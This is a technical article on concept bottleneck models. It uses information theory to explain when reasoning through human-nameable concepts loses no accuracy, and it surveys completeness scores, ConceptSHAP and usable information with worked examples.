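# When Can a Model Reason Only Through Human Concepts Without Losing Accuracy?

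## What it takes for a concept layer to lose nothing

A concept bottleneck model makes each prediction in two steps. It first estimates concepts, which are properties a person could name and check, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Researchers build such models so that users can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct any that are wrong. The restriction may reduce accuracy because the final step cannot use information in the input that the concepts leave out. Whether it does depends on how the input, the concepts and the answer are related, which can be stated exactly using information theory.

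*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on these models, illustrates the design with photographs of rooms. The model scores each photograph between 0 and 1 on concepts such as "indoor", "brightness" and "bed", and predicts from the scores whether the room is a living room or a bedroom. In one case, it wrongly gives "bed" a score of 0.8. A user sees that there is no bed and changes the score to 0.0, and the model then correctly predicts "living room" without retraining. Replacing a concept's score in this way is called an intervention.

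The concept encoder, g, turns an input x into concept values, and the label predictor, f, turns those values into a label, so the whole prediction is ŷ = f(g(x)). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple way to build such a model, which is to resize one layer of an ordinary neural network so that it has one unit per concept, and to add a training penalty that pulls each unit towards the value that human annotators assigned to that concept. The training data must therefore contain concept annotations as well as inputs and labels, though the finished model needs only the input. Systems from 2009 already recognised faces and animals by first predicting named attributes. End-to-end neural networks later overtook them in accuracy, which led to the perception of a trade-off between accuracy and the use of human concepts.

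Koh and colleagues distinguished three ways of training the two parts. Independent training fits f on the annotated concepts and fits g separately. Sequential training fits g first, then fits f on g's outputs. Joint training fits both at once, weighing errors on the label against errors on the concepts.

### Uncertainty before and after the concepts

Write X for the input, C for the concepts and Y for the label, each treated as a random quantity. The entropy of the label measures how uncertain it is before anyone has looked at the input:

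H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.811 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains once the input is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two,

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

or the amount of uncertainty about the label that the input removes. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when input and label are independent. Conditional mutual information applies the same subtraction to an observer who already knows the concepts:

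I(X;Y|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C).

I(X;Y|C) is how much information the input X adds about the label Y once the concepts C are known. The order of X and Y makes no difference, so I(Y;X|C) is the same number.

Suppose the room classifier had only three concepts, "television", "lamp" and "pillow". A hotel bedroom with all three would get the same concept profile (the full list of concept values for one input) as a living room with all three. Someone who knew only this profile would be unsure of the label until they saw whether the photograph had a bed in it, so I(Y;X|C) is positive. Adding "bed" as a concept would greatly reduce it.

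The chain rule for mutual information expands what X and C together reveal about Y in two ways:

I(X,C;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(C;Y|X)

I(X,C;Y) = I(C;Y) + I(X;Y|C)

If a fixed procedure computes the concepts from the input, then whoever has the input has the concepts too, and I(C;Y|X) = 0. Equating the two lines then gives

I(X;Y) = I(C;Y) + I(X;Y|C).

The input's information about the label is thus the sum of what the concepts carry and what they drop. *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* (Györfi, Linder and Walk, 2023) derives the same identity for any transformation of an input. A concept layer drops no information about the label exactly when I(Y;X|C) = 0, and a concept set with this property is called sufficient.

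I(Y;X|C) is the average, over inputs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(Y|x), the label probabilities given the input, and P(Y|c), the label probabilities given only its profile. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The average is therefore zero only if the divergence is zero for every input, ignoring inputs that have no chance of occurring. So a concept set is sufficient when, for every profile, all inputs that share it have the same label probabilities.

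Researchers usually write this as an assumption. Knab and colleagues state it as the conditional independence of y and x given c, which the architecture assumes. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes it as I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0 and argues that real concept sets typically violate it, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need.

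Annotators sometimes know more than the input shows. For example, a radiologist who has the patient's file may record a bone spur that the X-ray doesn't show. Then I(C;Y|X) is not zero, and the amount dropped becomes I(X;Y) − I(C;Y) + I(C;Y|X). The condition I(Y;X|C) = 0 still means the same thing, but a model that sees only the X-ray may no longer be able to recover C.

### Sufficient, and no larger than necessary

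Statisticians call this condition sufficiency, and it dates back to Fisher (1922). A statistic is any quantity computed from a sample, and a sufficient statistic should "summarize the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample" about an unknown parameter (Fisher, quoted in *Why Fuss about Statistical Sufficiency?*). For example, someone who tosses a coin ten times to learn its bias needs to keep only the number of heads, since the order of the tosses adds nothing. A concept profile is a statistic of the input, with the label in place of the coin's unknown bias. For statistics that are not sufficient, Fisher defined efficiency as the proportion of the available relevant information that they use. Completeness scores are attempts to grade concept sets in a similar way.

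A later result, the data processing inequality, explains why nothing after an insufficient concept layer can restore the information it lost. If a quantity Z depends on the label Y only through the input X, then I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), with equality exactly when I(X;Y|Z) = 0. When Z is the concept profile, this equality condition is the one already derived. Applying the inequality again to the label predictor f shows that its output cannot hold more information about the label than the profile did, however large f is.

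Sufficiency requires the concepts to carry enough information about the label, but it doesn't limit what else they carry. The raw input, such as the full list of an image's pixel values, is therefore sufficient. A minimal sufficient statistic retains the least information, in the sense that it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. For a label with finitely many possible values, it is the list of label probabilities P(Y|x), because this list distinguishes inputs only when their label probabilities differ, and every sufficient statistic must make those distinctions.

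Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned the two demands into a single optimisation problem. They look for a compressed version X̃ of the input that minimises

I(X̃;X) − β·I(X̃;Y),

where the number β sets the price of losing relevant information. At β = 0 the best solution sends every input to a single point. As β grows without limit, the solution becomes arbitrarily detailed. Their leading example is speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, yet it loses nothing about the words. It would be a very poor summary for someone who wanted to know who was speaking. The same holds for concepts: a set is sufficient for a particular label, and a list that serves perfectly for telling bedrooms from living rooms may be useless for estimating the rent.

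Györfi and colleagues describe the solution to this problem as a relaxed version of a minimal sufficient statistic. *To Compress or Not to Compress*, a 2023 review, justifies the relaxation on the grounds that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic. That claim is too strong for classification, where the list of label probabilities is always one. The difficulty is that this list may be as hard to compute and describe as the input it summarises.

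*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the concept layer itself, penalising I(X;C) and rewarding I(C;Y) during training. On a standard bird dataset, the penalty raised the accuracy of a jointly trained model with soft concepts (real-valued scores rather than yes or no) from 70.8% to 72.7%. The black-box baseline, a comparable model with no concept layer, reached 91.9%. On aPY, a dataset of everyday objects, a similar model improved from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%, close to the baseline's 86.6%. On a dataset of animals, however, several variants lost up to about a point. According to the paper's analysis, this kind of compression can reduce the accuracy lost to poor generalisation from limited data, but it cannot recover accuracy lost because the concepts lack information.

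Minimality also applies to single concepts. The unit for "bed" may hold enough information to recover whether there is a bed, along with much unrelated information. An ordinary concept bottleneck model is trained to predict each concept from its unit, which ensures that the unit holds enough information about the concept but does not keep other information out. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes "Minimal CBMs", which also predict each unit's value from its concept. This discourages the unit from holding information unrelated to the concept.

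### Same accuracy, different probabilities

"Lossless" can mean that the best accuracy attainable from the concepts equals the best attainable from the input. It can also mean that the concepts give the same label probabilities as the input does, for every input. Only the second meaning is equivalent to I(Y;X|C) = 0.

Suppose two equally likely inputs share a concept profile, and the label is 1 with probability 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. The most accurate rule based on the input answers 1 for both, and is right with probability (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. The most accurate rule based only on the profile also answers 1 for both, so the concept layer loses no accuracy.

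It has still lost information. Given the profile, the remaining uncertainty about the label is 0.811 bits, the entropy of a 75/25 coin. Given the input, it is 0.720 bits, the average of 0.469 bits (for 0.9) and 0.971 bits (for 0.6). The difference of about 0.09 bits is I(Y;X|C). The model assigns 75% confidence to both answers, so a user can't tell from the confidence scores which one deserves more trust.

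The loss also appears when mistakes carry unequal penalties. Suppose the penalty is 4 for wrongly answering 1 and 1 for wrongly answering 0, so that 1 is the better answer only when its probability exceeds 0.8. The best rule based on the input answers 1 in the 0.9 case, with an expected penalty of 0.4, and 0 in the 0.6 case, with an expected penalty of 0.6, for an average of 0.5. The best rule based only on the profile always answers 0, for an average of 0.75. The concept layer therefore raises the average penalty by half, even though it did not reduce plain accuracy.

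Györfi and colleagues proved more generally that a transformation of the input leaves the best achievable loss unchanged under every loss function if and only if the transformation is sufficient. They suspected that the result was already known, and it is closely related to the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem, which *Le Cam meets LeCun* (2014) applies to feature learning. Under logarithmic loss, which is −log of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, the lowest achievable average loss is H(Y|X) from the input and H(Y|C) from the concepts, and the difference is exactly I(Y;X|C).

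Knab and colleagues write that performance "necessarily degrades" when the concepts fail to encode everything the task requires. This is true if the task is to state the right probabilities, but the example above is a counterexample if the task is to pick the most likely label. Nearly all the experiments report accuracy, which depends only on the label picked.

In the other direction there is a guarantee. A small I(Y;X|C) does force the loss of accuracy to be small, and the proof is short. Fix an input x with profile c, and let y* be the likeliest label given x. The chance of being right from the input is P(y*|x). The highest label probability given the profile is at least P(y*|c). The difference between the two highest probabilities is therefore at most P(y*|x) − P(y*|c), and that is no more than the sum over all labels of |P(y|x) − P(y|c)|. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds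 this sum by the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm, with 1 bit equal to 0.693 nats). Averaging over inputs, and using the fact that an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, gives

accuracy lost ≤ √(2·I(Y;X|C)).

The sum in this argument counts every shift of probability twice, once for the label that gains and once for the label that loses. Half the sum is enough, which gives the sharper bound of Györfi and colleagues, √(I(Y;X|C)/2). The table applies both bounds to pairs of equally likely inputs that share a profile.

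| P(Y=1) for the two inputs | Best accuracy from input | Best accuracy from profile | I(Y;X\|C) in nats | √(2·I) | √(I/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.356 | 0.178 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.205 | 0.640 | 0.320 |
| 1.0 and 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.177 | 0.589 |

Accuracy starts to fall when the two inputs' probabilities are on opposite sides of one half, so that the inputs require different answers. The bounds depend only on how much information is lost, so for the pair in the top row they allow for a loss of accuracy that does not occur.

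They are also demanding. To guarantee a loss of at most one percentage point by the sharper bound, I(Y;X|C) must be no more than 0.0002 nats, and nobody can estimate so small a quantity for photographs. Györfi and colleagues construct a statistical test of whether a transformation is sufficient, and under mild conditions it makes only finitely many errors as data accumulate. But the test divides the input space into small cubes, and the number of examples must outgrow the number of cubes. An input of just 100 pixels gives 10¹⁰⁰ cubes if each is a tenth of a unit wide. The test therefore shows that sufficiency can be determined in principle, but it is impractical for images.

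### Four places where accuracy goes missing

An insufficient concept set is only one of the reasons why a trained model may fall short. The others are concepts predicted wrongly, a label predictor too simple for the task, and too little data. Let A(X) be the best accuracy that any rule can reach from the input, and A(C) the best that any rule can reach from the true concept profile, which is the accuracy ceiling. Let A(Ĉ) be the best that any rule can reach from the concept values that the encoder actually produces, and A_F(Ĉ) the best within the family F of label predictors that the designer allows. The shortfall of a real model then splits exactly:

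A(X) − model's accuracy = [A(X) − A(C)] + [A(C) − A(Ĉ)] + [A(Ĉ) − A_F(Ĉ)] + [A_F(Ĉ) − model's accuracy]

A(X) − A(C) is the accuracy lost because the concept set is insufficient. This loss can be large even in a simple problem. On a toy dataset from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), a model given the true concepts reached 74.5% accuracy, while a model given the input reached 99.3%. Neither more training nor a better network reduces this loss.

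A(C) − A(Ĉ) is the accuracy lost when the encoder predicts concepts wrongly, such as when it takes a long sofa for a bed. Some of these errors are plain mistakes, but others are unavoidable because the photograph cuts off the part of the room that would show which concept is correct. This is the only term that can be negative. Soft concept scores sometimes carry information about the label that the true concepts lack, which is known as leakage, and the model can then be more accurate than it would be with the true concepts. Knab and colleagues see an advantage of the architecture in letting a developer inspect the concept values to tell detection errors from errors in reasoning over correct concepts, whereas a black box mixes the two.

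A(Ĉ) − A_F(Ĉ) is the accuracy lost because the label predictor is too simple. Consider a hall light with a switch at each end that is lit when exactly one switch is up. The two switch positions are a sufficient concept set because they determine the label completely. But a linear predictor, which adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold, can get at most three of the four combinations right, so its accuracy is at most 75% if all four are equally common. Designers often choose linear predictors anyway because their weights are easy to read, and this does not always reduce accuracy much. When Koh and colleagues replaced a three-layer network with a single linear layer in a model that grades knee X-rays, accuracy stayed about the same, although interventions became less effective.

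The remaining gap, A_F(Ĉ) minus the model's accuracy, comes mainly from too little data. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) restates learning theory's terms for this distinction: approximation error is the shortfall of the best model in the permitted family, and estimation error is the further shortfall from having too little data to identify that model. Independent training adds to the remaining gap in a way that more data cannot fix, because it fits the label predictor to clean annotations and then feeds it noisy predictions, a mismatch that *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out.

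With limited data, a concept layer may even improve accuracy. *When More Foundation Models Means Less* (2026), which studies combining features from several large pretrained models, splits a trained predictor's error into the lowest error its features permit and an excess that comes from training on a finite sample. Adding features never raises the lowest possible error, but it can raise the excess by more than it reduces that minimum. A concept layer instead withholds part of the input, which can raise the minimum but never lower it, and may make the learning problem much easier.

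Koh and colleagues worked out a simple case of this. The input has d dimensions, k concepts are noisy linear functions of it, and the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts, so the concept set is sufficient by construction. As the number of training examples grows, the excess error of an independently trained bottleneck model, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

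where σ_C² and σ_Y² are the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the label. With 1,000 input dimensions, 10 concepts and concept noise a tenth as large as the label noise, the ratio is 0.1, so the concept layer removes nine tenths of the excess error. With concept noise ten times as large as the label noise the ratio is 0.91, and the advantage has nearly gone.

This matters for interpreting experiments because A(X) is never observed. Researchers instead compare a concept model with a black-box baseline, whose accuracy is also reduced by limited data. A concept model can therefore match the baseline even when its concept set is insufficient, if the concepts make the task easier to learn by enough to offset the lost information. It can also trail the baseline when its concept set is sufficient, if the encoder is poor or the label predictor is too simple. Espinosa Zarlenga observes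 that models with automatically generated concepts still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, and infers that their concept sets lack information present in the input. That may well be so, but establishing it from the accuracy gap would require ruling out the other three terms.

### When the label is its own concept

A concept layer can be sufficient without explaining anything. For example, a model that recognises living rooms could have "is a living room" as its only concept. The concept then equals the label, so once the concept is known, the model's input X adds no information about the label, and I(Y;X|C) = 0. The label predictor copies the concept to its output, while the concept encoder does the whole classification as a black box. Interventions also appear to work very well, because correcting the concept supplies the correct label.

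Requiring minimality does not exclude this case. If the input determines the label, the one-member set is minimal as well as sufficient. If it does not, the list of label probabilities P(Y|x) is both sufficient and minimal, but is an equally useless explanation. The set lacks a concept that someone could check without already knowing the answer. Koh and colleagues had this in mind when they recommended interventions for settings where a user can identify the concepts more easily than the label. For example, many people can report the colour of a bird's wing but cannot name the species.

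No formula in this chain depends on what a concept means or who can recognise it. Scrambling the concept profiles with any one-to-one code leaves I(Y;X|C) unchanged, even if no single entry then corresponds to anything a person could name.

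## A score for how complete a set of concepts is

Nobody can measure I(Y;X|C) directly for photographs or long texts, so researchers use a simpler test that measures how much of a model's accuracy remains when it must predict from the concepts alone. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) turned this test into a completeness score, which several later studies use or adapt.

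They started with an ordinary trained network, not a concept bottleneck model, and asked whether a list of concepts accounts for its decisions. An earlier method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), tests one concept at a time. It measures the share of a class's images for which moving the network's internal values slightly towards the concept raises the network's score for that class. Ten concepts may all do well on this test even if the list lacks the most important one.

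### From activations to a score

To calculate the score, we first divide the network at one of its layers. The first part, Φ, turns an input x into that layer's activations, which are lists of numbers, and the second part, h, turns the activations into class probabilities. Image networks usually have a separate list for each patch of the image. For example, one layer of VGG-16, a standard image network, has 512 numbers for each patch in a 7 × 7 grid of overlapping patches.

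A concept vector is a direction in the space of those 512 numbers. One way to find a vector for "grass" is to train a linear classifier to separate the activations of grassy patches from those of other patches, then use the direction that separates them. An algorithm can also search for useful directions, and people then work out what each one represents. In either case, the inner product of a patch's activations with the concept vector measures how closely the patch resembles the concept.

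Yeh and colleagues treat inner products below a threshold β as uninformative and set them to zero. They then rescale each patch's values to have length 1. Suppose a patch has inner products of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 with three concept vectors, and β is 0.2. The second value becomes zero, and dividing all three by the length √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 gives concept scores of 0.6, 0 and 0.8. They join the scores for all patches end to end into one list, v(x).

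This list has the wrong format for h, so a further map, g, converts concept scores back into activations. For g, Yeh and colleagues used a small neural network with two layers and 500 hidden units, trained to make the final predictions as accurate as possible while h stays fixed. Training g alone takes far less computation than training a new classifier, and keeping h ties the result to the network under study. The completeness score is

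η = (best accuracy of h(g(v(x))) − a) / (accuracy of the original network − a),

where a is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means that the concepts allow nothing better than a guess, and a score of 1 means that they allow the network's full accuracy.

Take a network that distinguishes 50 equally common classes, so random guessing has accuracy a = 0.02. If the network's accuracy is 0.90 and the highest accuracy possible using the concepts alone is 0.80, the score is 0.78/0.88 = 0.89. With two equally common classes, a = 0.50, and the same accuracies would give 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, because guessing accounts for more of both accuracies.

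When some classes are much more common than others, the score can depend heavily on the choice of a. Suppose a network diagnoses 95% of patients correctly in a population where 90% are healthy. Concepts that carry no information about the disease still allow 90% accuracy, since g can make h output "healthy" for every patient. If a is 0.5, the accuracy of a coin toss, these concepts score 0.40/0.45 = 0.89, the same as the useful concepts in the 50-class example. If a is 0.9, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, they score 0.

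The score is also lenient compared with an ordinary bottleneck, which has one value per concept. With 53 concepts and 49 patches, g would receive 2,597 real numbers, which also encode where in the image each concept appears. A set that scores as complete may therefore be far from sufficient when each of the 53 concepts is reduced to a yes-or-no answer.

### When one missing concept leaves nothing

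Yeh and colleagues use the logical function XOR to show why concepts need to be scored as a set. Their example extends the hall light with two switches to a light with m switches, which is on when an odd number of them are up. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the others. Someone who knows the positions of all but one switch can only guess whether the light is on, because the remaining switch is equally likely to make the count odd or even. If each switch's position is a concept, any m − 1 concepts therefore score 0 together, and all m score 1.

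A low score, then, does not show how far a set is from being complete. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) advises users who get a low score to label more concepts that might be relevant. In the XOR case, a user who followed this advice would see no improvement until they had labeled the last concept.

The example also raises the question of how to share the credit. If each concept's credit is the score it earns alone, every switch gets 0. If it is the fall in the score when that concept is absent, every switch gets 1, and the credits add up to m. Yeh and colleagues instead propose ConceptSHAP, an adaptation of the Shapley value from game theory. The credit for concept i is

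s_i = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other concepts. This is equivalent to adding the concepts one at a time in a random order, noting how much the score rises when concept i joins, and averaging over all orders.

With the switches, the score stays at 0 until the last concept is added, when it rises to 1. Each concept comes last in 1/m of the orders, so its credit is 1/m. The formula gives the same answer because the only set S that contributes contains all m − 1 other concepts, and its weight is (m − 1)!·0!/m! = 1/m.

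This result follows directly from two of the axioms behind the Shapley value. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the score of the full set, here 1, and symmetry requires interchangeable concepts to receive equal credit. Under the other two axioms, a concept that never changes the score gets no credit, and the credits for a weighted sum of two scores are the same weighted sum of the credits for each score. ConceptSHAP is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms.

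However, the credits do not distinguish a redundant concept from an essential one. Two duplicate concepts, either of which would determine the label alone, receive 1/2 each, because whichever is added first gets all the credit. Two switches that are useless apart also receive 1/2 each. Computing the credits exactly also takes a great deal of computation, since 53 concepts have about nine quadrillion subsets, and Yeh and colleagues estimated them by regression.

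### Shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues also used the score to discover concepts. Their algorithm adjusts the concept vectors and g together to make the correct labels as likely as possible. It also rewards vectors that lie close to their most similar patches and penalises vectors that resemble one another, which should make each concept easier to recognise.

They first tested it on synthetic images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, in random colours and positions. Each image had 15 yes-or-no labels, which depended only on the first five shapes. One label was whether the third shape was present, and another was whether exactly one of the second and third was. A complete set of concepts therefore had to include all five of those shapes but did not need the other ten.

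Twenty graduate students then looked at the ten patches closest to each discovered vector and picked the shape the patches had in common. Each student judged two methods, so every method had eight judges. The comparison included principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most; k-means, which groups similar activations; and two versions of ACE, which clusters pieces of images.

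| Method | Relevant shapes identified (of 5) | Answers agreeing with the most common one (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| ACE with square patches | 3.0 | 4.625 |
| ACE with image segments | 2.75 | 4.75 |

A set of concepts can be incomplete even when its concepts are easy to recognise. The students mostly agreed on what the other methods' concepts showed, but each of those methods missed more than one of the five relevant shapes on average, and ACE with image segments missed more than two. Some methods found the same shape twice, and others found irrelevant shapes.

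The second test used photographs of 50 animal classes and a network with an accuracy of 0.9. The algorithm found 70 concepts, and 53 remained after near-duplicates were removed. Completeness stayed above 0.9 across a wide range of settings for the reward and penalty. Some concepts were parts of animals, such as an oval head with large black eyes that rabbits, squirrels and weasels share. Others were scenery, including grass, sky or sea, and a grey background like asphalt. Grass ranked among the most important concepts for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Someone listing animal features by hand would probably have left out grass, even though it helps to reproduce the network's accuracy.

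For film reviews, four concepts were enough for a score of 0.97. The network classified reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9, so if a is 0.5, the accuracy using only the concepts was about 0.89. The phrases closest to the first concept often contained "worst" or "awful", and those closest to the second contained milder negative words such as "not" and "doesn't". The third concept was mildly positive and tended to pick out discussion of the plot. The fourth was strongly positive, with words such as "excellent" and "wonderful". The four concepts' ConceptSHAP credits were 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. These add up to 0.90, though under the efficiency property they should add up to 0.97, perhaps because they were estimated by regression.

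Yeh and colleagues also added five random phrases from one concept to the end of every test review. The network's average output, which had been 0.516, fell to 0.103 for the first concept and 0.364 for the second, and rose to 0.594 for the third and 0.678 for the fourth. These changes are evidence that the network responds to the concepts, which a completeness score cannot show. The high completeness score is less surprising because three or four grades of praise and criticism are almost the same thing as the label, and every ten-word stretch of a review had its own concept scores.

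*CEBaB* (2022) is more informative because people had chosen the concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise) in advance. It applied the same score to networks that process restaurant reviews, and every network scored above 0.9.

### Complete for which model, or for which task?

The formula compares predictions with the true labels, but divides by the accuracy of a particular network. Yeh and colleagues note that the score can also describe the task without reference to a network. In that version, a classifier predicts the label directly from the concepts, and the denominator is 1 − a. If the concepts in the 50-class example still allow an accuracy of 0.80, their score falls from 0.89 to 0.78/0.98 = 0.80. If the input does not fully determine the label, no concept set can reach 1 in this version, even one that preserves everything in the input.

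Neither version measures how often the concept-based predictor agrees with the network. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (2023), which applies the score to named concepts for birds and animals, describes it as indicating consistency between the two sets of predictions, but that does not follow from the formula. If the network and the concept-based predictor are each right on 90% of inputs but make their mistakes on different ones, the score is 1 even though they agree on only 80%.

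Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, measure agreement directly. Their model completeness error is the smallest average gap between the network's outputs and those of any function of the concepts (the root mean square, to be exact). They bound it by first encoding the activations as concepts and then decoding the concepts back into activations. If the decoder restores the activations perfectly, h gives its original output and the completeness error is zero. If it restores them imperfectly, then

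completeness error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where L is the most by which h can magnify a change in the activations.

They tested the bound on ResNet-50, another image network, with five kinds of encoder and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. Just before the final layer, the error in the reconstructed network's output was only about a quarter of the bound, because most reconstruction errors lay in directions that hardly affect the output. Replacing the decoder and h with a newly trained predictor reduced the error by at most about 9%, so keeping the original h added little error, at least for this network.

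Dividing by a network's accuracy can also produce scores above 1. In *GCExplainer*, Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) studied networks that classify graphs, which are sets of nodes and connections such as molecules or discussion threads. They clustered the nodes' activations and treated each cluster as a concept. Their completeness score was the raw accuracy of a decision tree that predicts the label from the clusters, with no correction for guessing. The tree was more accurate than the network on four of seven datasets. It reached 1.000 against the network's 0.952 on artificial graphs containing 3 × 3 grids, and 0.967 against 0.899 on discussion threads from Reddit.

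The data processing inequality allows this. The clusters cannot hold more information about the label than the activations do, but a decision tree may use that information better than the network's last layers. With two types of thread, a = 0.5, and the Reddit result becomes 0.467/0.399 = 1.17 on the scale of Yeh and colleagues. The correction also changes scores below 1. In a task of predicting whether molecules cause mutations, Magister and colleagues took an accuracy of 0.713 to mean that the concepts describe 71.3% of the dataset. The network's accuracy was 0.869, so the corrected score, again with a = 0.5, is 0.213/0.369 = 0.58.

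### Information that a predictor can use

In theory, the numerator of the completeness score uses the best accuracy over every possible g. In practice, it uses the accuracy of whichever g the researcher trains, so the score depends on that choice. For the hall light with two switches, a linear predictor reaches at most 75% accuracy, which gives a score of (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.5 in the task version. A two-layer network gets all four cases right and scores 1 on the same concepts.

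*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) reports the same problem in models trained to add two handwritten digits. The concepts were the identities of the digits, which fully determine the sum. Yet models whose label predictors had only linear expressive power were very inaccurate when they had to rely on the concepts alone. A score computed with a two-layer g would not have revealed this problem.

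An unrestricted g causes the opposite problem, because it can make a meaningless concept complete. The 2022 restatement of the score drops the threshold and the rescaling, so each concept score is a plain inner product. In a finite set of images with different activations, a single random direction will almost certainly give every image a different concept score. An unrestricted g could then be a lookup table that returns the correct answer for each one. A limited g, tested on images outside its training set, cannot do this.

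Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a theory for such cases. They begin with a predictive family V, the set of predictors that an observer is able to use. The observer's uncertainty about Y given X is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any member of the family achieves:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y).

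Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty when the observer gets to see X:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the two can differ greatly. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but a reader who cannot decrypt it can use almost none of it.

In the hall light example, let V be logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the switch positions into a probability. The switches carry 1 bit of information about the light. But logistic regression can do no better than answer 50% in all four cases, because any weights that improve the answer in some cases worsen it by more in others. The usable information is therefore 0 bits. If we add a third value, computed from the first two, for whether exactly one switch is up, logistic regression can read the answer from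 it, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

The third value adds nothing new, so ordinary mutual information stays the same, as the data processing inequality requires. Usable information does not obey that inequality, because processing can put existing information into a form that a limited predictor can use. The early layers of a neural network do this for the later ones. For a concept bottleneck model, the natural choice of V is the family of label predictors that the designer allows.

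Usable information is also easier to estimate than ordinary mutual information, which has no comparably reliable estimator for data with many dimensions. Xu and colleagues proved that for a predictive family of limited complexity, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) extends usable information to measure what is usable in one quantity beyond what another already provides. When the first quantity is the input X and the second is the concepts C, this is a practical counterpart of I(Y;X|C).

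### A score based on information

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the accuracy-based score can be perfect when the concepts do not capture all the relevant information in the input. They propose the ratio

I(C;Y) / I(X,C;Y),

which is 1 exactly when I(Y;X|C) = 0. The earlier pair of inputs with label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 shows how far the scores can diverge. The concept layer costs no accuracy there, so the accuracy-based score is 1 if a = 0.5. But the two inputs share a profile, and a profile that never varies carries no information about the label, so the ratio is 0.

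Havasi and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a model with extra, unnamed values beside the concepts. They compare how well it predicts the label when it infers those values from the input with how well it does when it infers them from the concepts alone. Both figures come from trained networks, so the result again depends on the information those networks can use.

Debot and Marra show that such a model can score 1 and still be opaque. In their example the concepts are sufficient, but the label predictor ignores them and relies entirely on one unnamed value. That value contains only information that is also in the concepts, so the ratio is 1. But a user who inspects the predictor's weights learns nothing about how any concept affects the answer.

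### Counting instead of training

For yes-or-no concepts, we can avoid training g. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) sets out three axioms for measuring how a concept relates to a model's predictions. First, each example contributes separately to the total. Second, splitting an example into two with the same values and the same combined probability does not change the total. Third, an example's contribution is high when the concept and the prediction agree and low when they do not.

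They then examined the completeness score for a single concept c and a model M, each with the value +1 for yes and −1 for no. They replaced the true labels with the model's own answers, on the grounds that the true outcome is irrelevant to what influences the model. The best accuracy in the numerator then becomes

S = ½ + ½ · Σ |E[M | c = ℓ]| · P(c = ℓ),

where the sum covers ℓ = +1 and ℓ = −1, and E[M | c = ℓ] is the model's average answer among inputs with that concept value. The theorem holds because the best guess for each concept value is the model's more common answer, which is right with probability (1 + |E[M | c = ℓ]|)/2.

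Suppose 20% of images contain stripes, and the model answers "zebra" for 90% of those and for 5% of the rest. The average answers are 0.8 and −0.9, so S = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.94. A concept unrelated to the model's answers would still score 0.78, because the model answers "not zebra" for 78% of all images. S therefore needs a correction for the most common answer before it is a useful measure of how well stripes account for the model's answers.

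Feng and colleagues relate completeness to whether a concept is sufficient for a prediction. Under certain conditions, they relate TCAV to whether the concept is necessary. The concept "Persian cat" is sufficient but not necessary for predicting "cat", so the two methods can rank it very differently.

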